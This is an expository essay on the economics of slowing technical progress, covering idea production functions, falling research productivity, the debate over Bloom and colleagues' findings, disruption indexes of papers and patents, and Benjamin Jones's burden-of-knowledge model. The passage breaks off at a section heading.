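# Why technical progress slows, and whether AI can be slowed, stopped or coordinated

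## What it means to slow, stop or steer technical progress

Technical progress is the growth of what people know how to make and do. It includes new materials, machines, medicines and methods, as well as improvements to old ones, and over long periods it accounts for most of the rise in living standards. Charles Jones (2021) estimates in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Far more people work in research now than in the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster, and since about 1970 it has mostly grown more slowly.

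The first question is why technical progress has slowed without anyone deciding that it should. The second is whether people can choose to slow it when they think a technology is arriving faster than they can make it safe. People now ask this mostly about artificial intelligence. Economists study the unplanned slowdown and policy writers argue about the planned one, usually without reading each other's work, but the amount of effort that goes into research matters to both.

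### Kinds of slowing

"Slowing technology" can mean slowing invention, which is finding out how to do something, or slowing deployment, which is putting an invention to wide use. For example, deployment is slowed or stopped when a company synthesises a drug but must wait years for permission to sell it, or when a government forbids a weapon that its engineers already know how to build.

The difference between limiting invention and limiting deployment matters because knowledge is hard to withdraw once it exists. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design, which ten factories can use as easily as one once somebody has worked it out. A limit on deployment therefore has to restrain everyone who has the knowledge, while a limit on invention has to restrain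 only those able to discover it, often a smaller group. But whoever limits invention must judge a technology that nobody has yet seen.

Slowing progress is also different from lowering the level it finally reaches. A country that lays railway track at half speed still ends up with the same network, only later. If it decides to leave half its towns unconnected, the network will be smaller however fast the crews work. Similarly, a delay differs from permanent abandonment because it ends on a set date or when a condition is met, such as passing a safety test. It can take decades to tell which of the two has happened, since the condition for ending a temporary halt may never be met, and a later government may repeal a ban that was meant to be permanent.

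People who want to change the pace of a technology can do four things. Stopping means ending its development or use, for a time or for good. In 1995, for example, a group of states agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind. Slowing means letting the work continue at a lower rate, as drug regulators do when they require several rounds of human trials before doctors may prescribe a new medicine. Coordinating means that several actors each hold back on the understanding that the others will too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Ordering means choosing what comes first. A health ministry might fund vaccines against a family of viruses before it funds any experiment that could make those viruses spread more easily. The four are often combined, and a coordinated stop is probably the most ambitious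 combination.

### Progress studies and its measures

Much of the recent writing on why progress speeds up or slows down is known as progress studies. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed the name in *The Atlantic* in July 2019. Cowen posted an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that the relevant scholarship was scattered across fields whose members don't attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals. Collison keeps a list of what followed, including the online magazine *Works in Progress*.

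Some historians of science objected, in The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?*, that progress had been central to historical writing for generations, and that words such as "successful" and "brilliant" had often served as excuses for colonial expropriation and social exclusion. Cowen had already answered a version of the first complaint by pointing out that the original article discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. The second complaint is harder to dismiss, since any measure of progress involves a choice about what to count. The founders wanted to speed progress up, but their findings can also help people who want to slow it, because they show which causes of progress to cut back.

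The usual measure of technical progress is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Statisticians calculate it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the output of American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, so total factor productivity grew 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded).

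Robert Solow made the first such calculation in the 1950s, and the result surprised economists. As the progress-studies writer Jason Crawford recounts in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, American output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949 while capital per worker rose by only about 30 percent, so most of the gain had to come from something other than more machines.

That something is often taken to be technology, but the measure covers more. Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for any kind of shift in the relation between inputs and output, and his contemporary Moses Abramovitz, whom *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* quotes, called the leftover "a measure of our ignorance". The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it includes efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources, as well as technological change. Its growth rate also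 fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, though technology is unlikely to have advanced only half as much in the second year. The figure is a fair guide to technology over decades, but not over a year or two.

Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. If 1,000 researchers once kept productivity growing at 2 percent a year and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved even though growth has not changed. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that research productivity has fallen sharply in every area they examined.

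### The idea production function

Economists tie these quantities together with an idea production function, an equation relating the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already known. A common form is

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, meaning everything people know that helps them produce things, and dA/dt is how much they add to it per year. S is research effort. In the simplest versions S is the number of researchers, but it can include equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, models research as using both labour and capital. The constant δ determines how many ideas a given effort yields when everything else stays the same.

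The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers partly repeating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. Duplication makes λ less than 1, and at 0.5, twice as many researchers find only about 41 percent more ideas.

The exponent φ (phi) matters most for the argument. It measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Old discoveries help with new ones, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, which he compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. φ is the net result of these two effects. When it is above zero, a researcher today finds more new ideas per year than an equally able predecessor did, and when it is below zero, fewer. One reason φ might be low is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that an innovator must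 learn before reaching the edge of a field.

Living standards depend on percentage growth, so the next step is to divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate. Paul Romer's 1990 model made this assumption. It also implies that more researchers should produce faster growth, but Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that industrial economies did not show this pattern. His revised model allows φ to be less than 1. The growing stock of ideas is then in the denominator and lowers the growth rate, unless S rises to offset it.

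A made-up economy shows how strong the drag is. It starts with 100 ideas and 1,000 researchers, who add two ideas in the first year, so the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent. At that rate the stock doubles about every 35 years. The table gives the number of researchers needed to hold growth at 2 percent as the stock doubles twice, with no duplication (λ = 1).

| φ | Researchers at 100 ideas | At 200 ideas | At 400 ideas |
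|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| −2 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |

The row for φ = 0 is the easiest to check by hand, because each researcher finds the same number of ideas per year whatever the stock. Growth of 2 percent requires two new ideas a year when the stock is 100 and four when it is 200, so it takes twice as many researchers. At φ = 0.5 each researcher finds more ideas as the stock grows, but the economy still needs more researchers because the number of new ideas required grows faster than each researcher's output. Research productivity can therefore fall while scientists become more able. Duplication makes the required number of researchers grow faster, so with λ at 0.5 the row for φ = 0 would run from 1,000 to 4,000 to 16,000.

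Jones finds that aggregate American data fit a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, which is the harshest row of the table. For computer chips alone, he gets the equivalent of 0.8. Both estimates are rough, and the aggregate one is subject to all the imprecision of total factor productivity.

Under the equation, if research effort S grows at a steady rate n, the stock of ideas eventually grows at a rate of λn/(1−φ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015. At that rate, with φ at −2 and λ at 1, the stock of ideas would eventually grow by about 1.4 percent a year.

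If S stops growing, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls. In the made-up economy with φ = 0, the original 1,000 researchers keep adding two ideas a year. After 50 years the stock is 200 and growth is 1 percent, and after 150 years the stock is 400 and growth is half a percent. More generally, as *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) sets out, the stock grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(1−φ), which is slower than any exponential.

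Crawford draws a hopeful lesson from the same model. He argues that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, but progress accelerated anyway because people kept putting more effort, with better tools, into finding them. He reads the equation correctly, but it also means that growth depends on research effort continuing to expand. Crawford points out that population growth, the main source of new researchers, may reach zero by the end of this century.

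All of this depends on the form of the equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a version with no fishing out, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of S. Constant effort would then sustain constant growth, and each doubling of effort would add the same amount to the growth rate.

### Research effort as something people control

People control S more directly than any other term in the equation. They decide how many researchers to train and hire, how much equipment to buy, and what the researchers may work on. Progress slows when S grows too slowly to offset the rising stock of ideas, whether nobody planned it or somebody deliberately cut S or held back its growth.

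Whether a deliberate cut in research delays progress or permanently slows it depends on φ. Take the made-up economy again, with φ = 0 and a research workforce that grows by 2 percent a year. Suppose a government permanently halves the workforce, which then keeps growing at 2 percent from the lower base. Growth in ideas drops at once to 1 percent and then climbs back towards 2. The stock of ideas ends up at about half of what it would otherwise have been at any given date, which puts it about 35 years behind. Jones calls this a level effect. In models with φ below 1, the share of people in research changes the level of the growth path but not the long-run growth rate. If Romer's assumption were true instead, the same cut would halve growth permanently.

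The effect of a temporary halt fades over time if research effort recovers fully. If all research in this economy stops for five years and then resumes at the size it would have reached anyway, the stock of ideas is about 10 percent behind when work restarts and only 3 or 4 percent behind fifty years later. If research instead resumes with the workforce at its old size, progress stays five years behind permanently. Predicting the effect of a halt therefore requires knowing what happens to the researchers, money and machines in the meantime, as well as how long the halt lasts.

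S should count roughly the whole world's research effort, because ideas are nonrival and cross borders. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries for this reason; Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, also grow from ideas invented elsewhere. If a country with a tenth of all researchers gave up research entirely, growth in the example would at first fall from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, and the world would eventually be about five years behind where it would otherwise have been. No single party sets the total research effort, which is the basic reason to coordinate and also the basic reason coordination is difficult.

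Treating S as one number hides the fact that research needs many inputs at once, and a shortage of one can hold up all the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such inputs weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Restricting a field's scarcest input may therefore slow it much more than cutting all inputs evenly. Which input is scarcest can change. If AI systems take over research, and especially if they start building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), S could grow as fast as companies can add chips and electricity, without waiting for people to grow up and train.

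An equation with a single stock of ideas cannot show which ideas come first. Modelling their order requires a small extension to two stocks, one for a dangerous technology and one for the protection against it, each with its own researchers and its own φ. Moving researchers from one to the other changes which technology arrives first, even if the total number of researchers stays the same.

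## The evidence that technical progress has slowed

American total factor productivity grew more than three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as in the following quarter-century. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made the contrast famous in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He puts growth at 1.89 percent a year for 1920–70 and 0.57 percent for 1970–94. Daily Quiddity (2016) reports these figures, along with a partial recovery in the decade to 2004. Over fifty years, the first rate would multiply the output from a given amount of labour and capital by about 2.5, and the second by only 1.3.

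The official Bureau of Labor Statistics series covers private business outside farming, while Gordon's covers the whole economy, so it is safer to compare periods within one series than across the two.

| Period | Total factor productivity growth, percent a year | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | just over 1 | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9 | official |
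| 2000–2007 | 1.3 | official |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | official |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | official |

Growth since 2019 has been faster than in the dozen years before, but still only about half the rate Gordon finds for 1920–70. The pandemic makes the recent years hard to interpret. The official annual figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) show a rise of 3.9 percent in 2021, a fall of 1.1 percent in 2022, and then rises of 1.6, 1.5 and a preliminary 0.8 percent.

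The Bureau has so far published only labour productivity, or output per hour worked, for 2026. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in 2007–19. But labour productivity also rises when companies give each worker more equipment, and in 2025 extra capital contributed slightly more to its growth than total factor productivity did. Analysts at the rating agency Fitch estimate that total factor productivity has grown 1.6 percent a year over the past three years, compared with 1.2 percent since 1965, according to Capital's *Fitch*, a Turkish news report from November 2026. They think it is too early to call AI the main cause. Three years is also a short period compared with the revival of the late 1990s, which lasted about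 ten years.

### How Gordon and Cowen read the figures

The slowdown appears in other measures and other countries. Gordon (2018) reports in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* that American output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year in 1920–70, 1.75 percent in 1970–2006 and 0.97 percent in 2006–16. In Western Europe the rate fell from 4.76 percent in 1950–70 to 0.55 percent in 2006–16, and in the richer economies of East Asia from 6.71 to 1.45 percent. Europe and East Asia were rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that Americans already used, so some of that fall was inevitable.

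Gordon acknowledges that slower gains in schooling explain part of the American decline. Once most people finish high school, a country can't get the same gain again. He cites estimates that education's contribution to growth fell from 0.41 percentage points a year in 1960–80 to 0.26 in 1980–2005. That drop of 0.15 points is small compared with the fall of more than one point in productivity growth after 1970.

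Gordon explains the rest by the inventions themselves. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and antibiotics changed almost every part of daily life, and he thinks these changes could happen only once. People went from travelling by horse and sail in 1820 to flying in a Boeing 707 in 1958. Computers transformed offices but did much less for construction, mining, transport or health care, and most of their effect on American productivity came between 1996 and 2006. Crawford objects that every invention happens only once, so this can't be what set the period apart. Crawford is right, but Gordon's case also depends on how much the inventions raised output, and the growth figures support that part of it.

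Tyler Cowen had reached a similar diagnosis in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, arguing that Americans had used up the easy gains from free land, from sending bright but unschooled children to school, and from the great technologies of the previous century. He emphasized the slow growth of median incomes and observed that much of the internet provides cheap enjoyment but little revenue. Unlike Gordon, he expected new breakthroughs to end the stagnation eventually. Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) discussed both men's arguments and called it a valid fear that future growth in income per person would be closer to 1.5 percent a year than 2 percent.

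### Research effort and what it yields

Growth might have slowed because people were trying less, rather than because progress had become harder. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb therefore measured both effort and results to calculate research productivity.

For most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers, rather than counting researchers directly. They call the result the effective number of researchers. This method converts money spent on laboratories and equipment into the number of skilled people it could have hired. It also roughly adjusts for talent, because a company that hires weaker researchers should be paying them less.

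Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, which corresponds to continuous growth of 35 percent a year. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. With the 1971 workforce counted as 1, research productivity fell from 35 percent to about 1.9 percent (35 ÷ 18). At the 2014 level of productivity, a workforce of the 1971 size would have needed about 36 years to double the transistor count instead of two. The decline averaged nearly 7 percent a year over the 43 years (The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives 6.8), so research productivity in chips halved about every ten years.

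The work changed over this period. Crawford describes how engineers in the early 1970s mechanised manual steps to make features ten microns across, while their successors use extreme ultraviolet light at scales where the randomness of single atoms spoils the pattern. The 18-fold figure also includes all research spending by the main chip companies, including research unrelated to chips. Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold rise when they count only semiconductor research. On that estimate, research productivity halved about every 14 years.

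For crops, they compare the growth of corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields with the research aimed at raising them, and again find that effort grew much faster than results. For medicine, they measure output as years of life saved through lower death rates from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease. That range is so wide that the individual estimates deserve little trust.

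They also looked at American companies listed on the stock market, measuring the output of research as growth in sales, market value, employment or revenue per worker. According to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University account of an early version of the work, research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the companies, by about 10 percent a year on average. The same growth took 15 times as many researchers as it had 30 years earlier. The company data are useful because they can capture gains from replacing an exhausted product with a new one, which data on a single crop such as wheat miss. But a company can also increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, without a new idea.

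Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity in the American economy as total factor productivity growth divided by total research effort. They find that it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. Research effort grew roughly twentyfold while total factor productivity growth fell by about half, so research productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 20 even if growth had not slowed.

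### The critique by Guzey and co-authors

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that very little of this concerns ideas in the ordinary sense. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the quantity in question by a fixed percentage. By that definition, each chip researcher became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show each researcher becoming about 64,000 times more productive, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 with 18 times the researchers.

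Both results are true whenever φ lies between zero and one. Each researcher then adds more transistors than a predecessor did, but these are a smaller percentage of a much larger total. Sustaining exponential growth has become harder, and Bloom and colleagues concede in their paper that a title to that effect would have been more accurate.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change the definition from case to case. Life expectancy and crop yields both rise in a roughly straight line, but Bloom and colleagues count years of life gained for medicine and percentage growth for crops. If researchers choose the definition that makes past progress look steady, measured output can hardly change, and the result depends only on the number of researchers. Guzey and colleagues calculate that under a third definition, in which each additional year of life takes more ideas than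 the one before, medical research productivity would have risen slightly instead of declining.

This criticism of the individual cases is sound, but it weakens the figure for the whole economy much less. Guzey and colleagues themselves point out that American total factor productivity has risen by about the same amount each year since 1950. If research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, it rose about 15-fold between 1950 and 2014. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell by a factor of about 15, even when progress is measured in fixed amounts rather than percentages.

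Guzey and colleagues also doubt that employers pay for ability, and dividing spending by wages corrects for ability only if they do. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about a fifth more than the average man with a four-year degree. If the best engineers have since moved from chips to software, 18 times the spending may have bought much less than 18 times the ability. Guzey and colleagues start from the estimate of an 8-fold increase and show that the increase would disappear if half of semiconductor research now served other uses, the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, and older companies had become half as efficient. But those three adjustments are suppositions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

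They mainly criticize the use of total factor productivity to measure innovation. The American figure fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Recessions and oil shocks might explain that fall, but Italy's is harder to explain that way. Italian total factor productivity was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled and the country's technology had almost certainly not regressed. The measure also falls when capital and workers are put to less productive uses, so even decades of data from a single country can mislead.

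Output statistics also miss the value of free goods. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, readers gained a far larger reference work, but the sales of the old ones vanished from national output. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Guzey and colleagues quote, says that the statistics suit "a steel-and-wheat economy". Gordon, however, argues in Finance & Development (2016) that the statistics missed even more before 1970 and that the errors shrank afterwards. For example, the consumer price index left out cars until 1936, so it missed their early improvement. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse, and it is not clear that it has.

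An unrecorded gain of one percentage point a year would remove most of the growth slowdown since 1970, but mismeasurement would have to be far larger to explain away the fall in research productivity. For research productivity to have stayed constant while effort grew twentyfold, true growth would have had to rise from around 1.9 percent a year to nearly 40 percent. Heavy duplication among researchers lowers the required rate, but with λ at 0.5 it is still a little over 8 percent a year, far more than the failure to count Wikipedia could account for.

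Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021, in a response that Guzey and colleagues print with their essay. They say the original paper is about exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit, and that straight-line progress from exponentially growing effort strengthens their finding. They also ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of equally good researchers was working on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. They don't defend total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, or address the point that single fields always become less productive while new ones open. Bloom had already conceded that point in an interview with Cowen, where he said the question was whether enough new fields appear to compensate. The argument therefore rests mostly on the economy-wide figure, which is the one that depends on total factor productivity.

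### Disruptive papers and patents

We can also look for a slowdown in the research itself rather than in economic output. Counting papers or patents doesn't help, because, as Gordon notes, patents kept increasing while productivity slowed. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) instead uses citations to score how far each of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million American patents displaced earlier work.

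Their score, the CD index, uses every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites either the work being scored or something in its reference list. A later paper counts +1 if it cites the work but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average, so it runs from −1 to 1. If ten later papers split into six, two and two, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The idea is that people stop citing a disruptive discovery's predecessors. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists and physicists a standard way to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22, because its users kept citing the work it built on. A low score doesn't mean that work is unimportant, since Kohn won a Nobel Prize for that line of research.

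The average disruption score of papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medical devices, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. This resembles the result for chips, where a growing volume of research also produced important advances at a steady rate.

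Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) say in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline comes largely from gaps in the databases. If a paper's record lists no references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so every paper that cites the work counts +1 and its score is automatically 1. Suppose 30 percent of the records from an early year lack references, 3 percent from a later year do, and the rest average 0.02 in both years. The overall average then drops from 0.31 to 0.05 even though the research has not changed. Holst and colleagues found that a plotting error had hidden these records in the published charts but left them in the calculations. When they looked up the original documents, most did have references. They also showed that randomly shuffled citations produce a similar decline as long as the faulty records are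 included.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that papers and patents still show a statistically significant decline after works without references are excluded, even with their critics' preferred data and regression model. They added that the critics' dataset contains nearly three times as many papers without references as their own, partly because it includes types of document with poor records. Their reply makes it likely that some decline is real, but it doesn't show that the decline is as large as first reported, since a small change can be statistically significant in a sample of millions. Alexander Petersen and colleagues point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that longer reference lists also lower scores, whatever the quality of the research, because the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them. The 2023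 paper adjusted for this, but the two groups disagree about whether the adjustments were enough.

### Rising effort and the scarcity of ideas

The best-measured finding is that research effort has risen much faster than growth. This holds for chips under both the 8-fold and 18-fold estimates, and for the whole economy whether progress is counted in percentages or in fixed steps. Measured productivity has also grown more slowly since 1970 than in the fifty years before, although it is less certain how much of that slowdown reflects technology.

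Research productivity is a ratio, so it can fall for many reasons other than ideas becoming scarcer. Researchers may duplicate each other's work more, need longer training, or spend their time on things that national accounts don't record. Guzey and colleagues suspect that the way science is organised is to blame, in which case reform would help more than money. Disruption scores don't show whether ideas have become scarcer either, because they measure how people cite rather than how many discoveries remain to be made.

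Past growth required an expanding research effort under any of these explanations, so which one is right matters much less for predicting the effect of a cut in research than for predicting whether AI could raise research productivity. A machine that learns quickly would help a great deal if long training is the obstacle, but much less if few good ideas are left to find.

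## Why innovators need more training and larger teams

Long training could make research less productive even if there were as many undiscovered ideas as ever. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, modeled how this might happen and tested the model on American patent records. He is a different person from Charles Jones, who works on the idea production function.

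Jones starts from the facts that nobody is born knowing a field and that the amount to know changes over time. Parents can leave their children a factory, but not an engineering degree. Every generation has to learn from the beginning, at a limited speed and in a limited number of years. Jones points out that people must climb onto the shoulders of giants before they can stand on them, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates.

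Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a smaller part of their field, which means they need partners. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor developed the architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, and the project began to lag. According to the history Jones quotes, an engineer named Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do the next step.

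### Jones's equations

Jones pictures the knowledge in a field as a circle, with a different kind of knowledge at each point. The depth D is the total amount there is to learn. An innovator chooses a place on the circle and a breadth b, the fraction of the circle to master, and so learns an amount b · D. Education then costs

E = (b · D)^ε

where ε (epsilon) is a positive number that determines how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. Depth depends on the economy's productivity X, which has the same role here as the stock of ideas A in the idea production function:

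D = X^δ

This δ is an exponent, unlike the constant δ in the idea production function. Each advance leaves the next generation more to learn if δ is positive, and makes the field simpler if δ is negative.

The amount that one innovator adds to productivity per year is

θ = X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

The exponent χ (chi) covers the direct effects of existing knowledge on the search for new ideas, and it is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder to find. L is the number of people in the same specialty, and σ (sigma) measures how much they duplicate each other's work. Jones added the last term. He takes β (beta) to be positive, because people who know more facts and methods can combine them in more ways.

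Innovators choose the breadth, b, that maximizes their lifetime earnings from ideas minus the cost of their education. Increasing b by 1 percent raises those earnings by β percent and the cost of education by ε percent. Innovators stop broadening when the extra earnings equal the extra cost, which happens when education costs a share β/ε of those lifetime earnings, the same share in every generation.

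The rest follows from growth rates. If productivity grows at a rate g, so do incomes, and so does spending on education. This lets each generation increase the amount it learns at a rate g/ε. Meanwhile the depth of knowledge grows at δg. Breadth therefore changes at the rate

g_b = −(δ − 1/ε) · g

Expertise narrows if δ is greater than 1/ε, meaning that knowledge deepens faster than rising incomes allow people to learn it. The accumulation of knowledge alone doesn't narrow expertise, because richer generations can also afford more education.

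Suppose ε is 1, δ is 2 and β is 0.5. When productivity doubles, the field becomes four times as deep. Incomes also double, so the new generation learns twice as much as the old one, but this covers only half as large a fraction of the circle. With β at 0.5, halving the breadth cuts each innovator's output by 29 percent, apart from any effect through χ or crowding.

People with narrower expertise need larger teams. In the final version of the paper, Jones (2008) assumes that carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle. Someone who covers half the circle then needs one partner, and someone who covers a quarter needs three.

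Adding up the contributions of all innovators gives a steady growth rate of

g = (1 − σ) · g_L / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where g_L is the growth rate of the population, and in the long run also of the number of innovators. This has the same form as the long-run rate λn/(1−φ) from the idea production function, with 1 − σ in place of λ and χ − β(δ − 1/ε) in place of φ. The burden of knowledge therefore lowers φ, and growth with it, whenever δ is greater than 1/ε. In the numerical example, with no duplication, χ at zero and a population growing by 2 percent a year, productivity would grow by 2 percent if breadth stayed constant, but it grows by only 1.33 percent when expertise narrows.

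The burden lowers the growth that a given expansion of the workforce can sustain. As long as the number of innovators keeps rising at the same pace, it doesn't make growth fall year after year.

Education costs money in this version of the model but takes no time. In an appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones also makes training take longer the more people learn. Growth is then lower even if expertise stays equally broad, because people spend a smaller part of their lives on research.

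### The cost to a single career

A hypothetical example shows how longer training and narrower expertise combine to reduce a researcher's output. Suppose researchers retire at 65. Starting productive work at 31 instead of 23 shortens their careers from 42 years to 34, or by 19 percent. If a project that one person could once complete in a year now takes two specialists a year each, output per career falls from 42 projects to the equivalent of 17.

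| Researcher | Productive years | People per project | Projects per person over a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 23, works alone | 42 | 1 | 42 |
| Starts at 31, works alone | 34 | 1 | 34 |
| Starts at 31, works in a pair | 34 | 2 | 17 |

Output per person falls by 60 percent, so completing the same number of projects takes about two and a half times as many people. The need for a partner reduces output much more than the eight years of extra training do. In Jones's equation, needing a partner corresponds to halving b with β equal to 1.

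The true loss from a late start could be more than 19 percent if people do their most original work in their twenties, or less if the additional training makes them better at research. At the pace Jones measures for American inventors, about two-thirds of a year per decade, the starting age would take around 120 years to rise by eight years.

### Tests on American inventors

Jones used 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Each patent lists its inventors' names and the earlier patents it cites. The patent office doesn't record ages, so he wrote a program to look up 224,152 inventors on a website of birthdays compiled from public records, and found a unique match for 56,281.

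He used people's age at their first patent to measure how long they train. From 1985 onwards, the average age rose by 0.66 years per decade among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35. It rose in 29 of 36 technical categories, though the rise was statistically significant in only 12 of them. People who first patented after 35 showed no such trend, which makes sense if their late start had little to do with initial training.

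Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors who worked alone changed fields between one patent and the next, using the patent office's 414 classes. They switched a little over half the time, and the probability of switching fell by about 6 percent per decade. People who take longer between patents switch more often and are more likely to drop out of the data near the end of the period, which could produce a false decline in switching. He therefore counted only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other.

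Team size changed the most. The average patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 in 1999, a 35 percent increase, and the number rose in all 36 categories. Jones reports in the 2005 version that the time between an inventor's successive patents showed no clear trend over the period. If inventors appear on patents about as often as before but share each one with more people, each inventor accounts for fewer patents.

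Comparing fields is a more demanding test of the model, because it makes the unexpected prediction that training should be about equally long in every field, even the deeper ones, while team sizes differ. If a field is hard to enter, fewer people enter it, and those who do face less competition. Jones assumes that this continues until innovators in every field can expect the same lifetime income. Since they all spend the same share of it on education, they all get the same amount of education, which leaves those in deeper fields with narrower expertise.

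| Field | Average age at first patent | Inventors per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.91 |
| Organic compounds | 29.4 | 2.57 |
| Information storage | 29.0 | 2.21 |
| Nuclear technology and X-rays | 29.5 | 2.08 |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 |
| Amusement devices | 29.5 | 1.41 |

Inventors of toys and of nuclear equipment first patent at the same average age. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample includes only people who first patented between 23 and 33, and averages within a ten-year window can't differ by much. Jones gets similar results with other windows, but they are just as narrow.

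He also estimated the depth of knowledge behind each patent directly, by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back to 1975. In his simplest estimate, a patent whose citation tree is one standard deviation larger than average lists about 0.15 more inventors, and the effect is larger for the deepest trees. Lone inventors in deep areas are 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points less likely to change fields for each standard deviation. They are at most a tenth of a year older at their first patent. These results all agree with the model, but the effects other than the one on team size are small.

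The ages are the weakest part of the data. Jones needed inventors' postal codes to find their birthdays, and inventors gave one only if they hadn't yet assigned the patent to an employer or anyone else. His matches cover 7.5 percent of American inventors and leave out many who worked in company laboratories, where training is probably longest. The table's figure for drugs comes from just 74 people. The results on teams and field switching don't depend on the birthdays, so they deserve more confidence.

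### The age of great achievements

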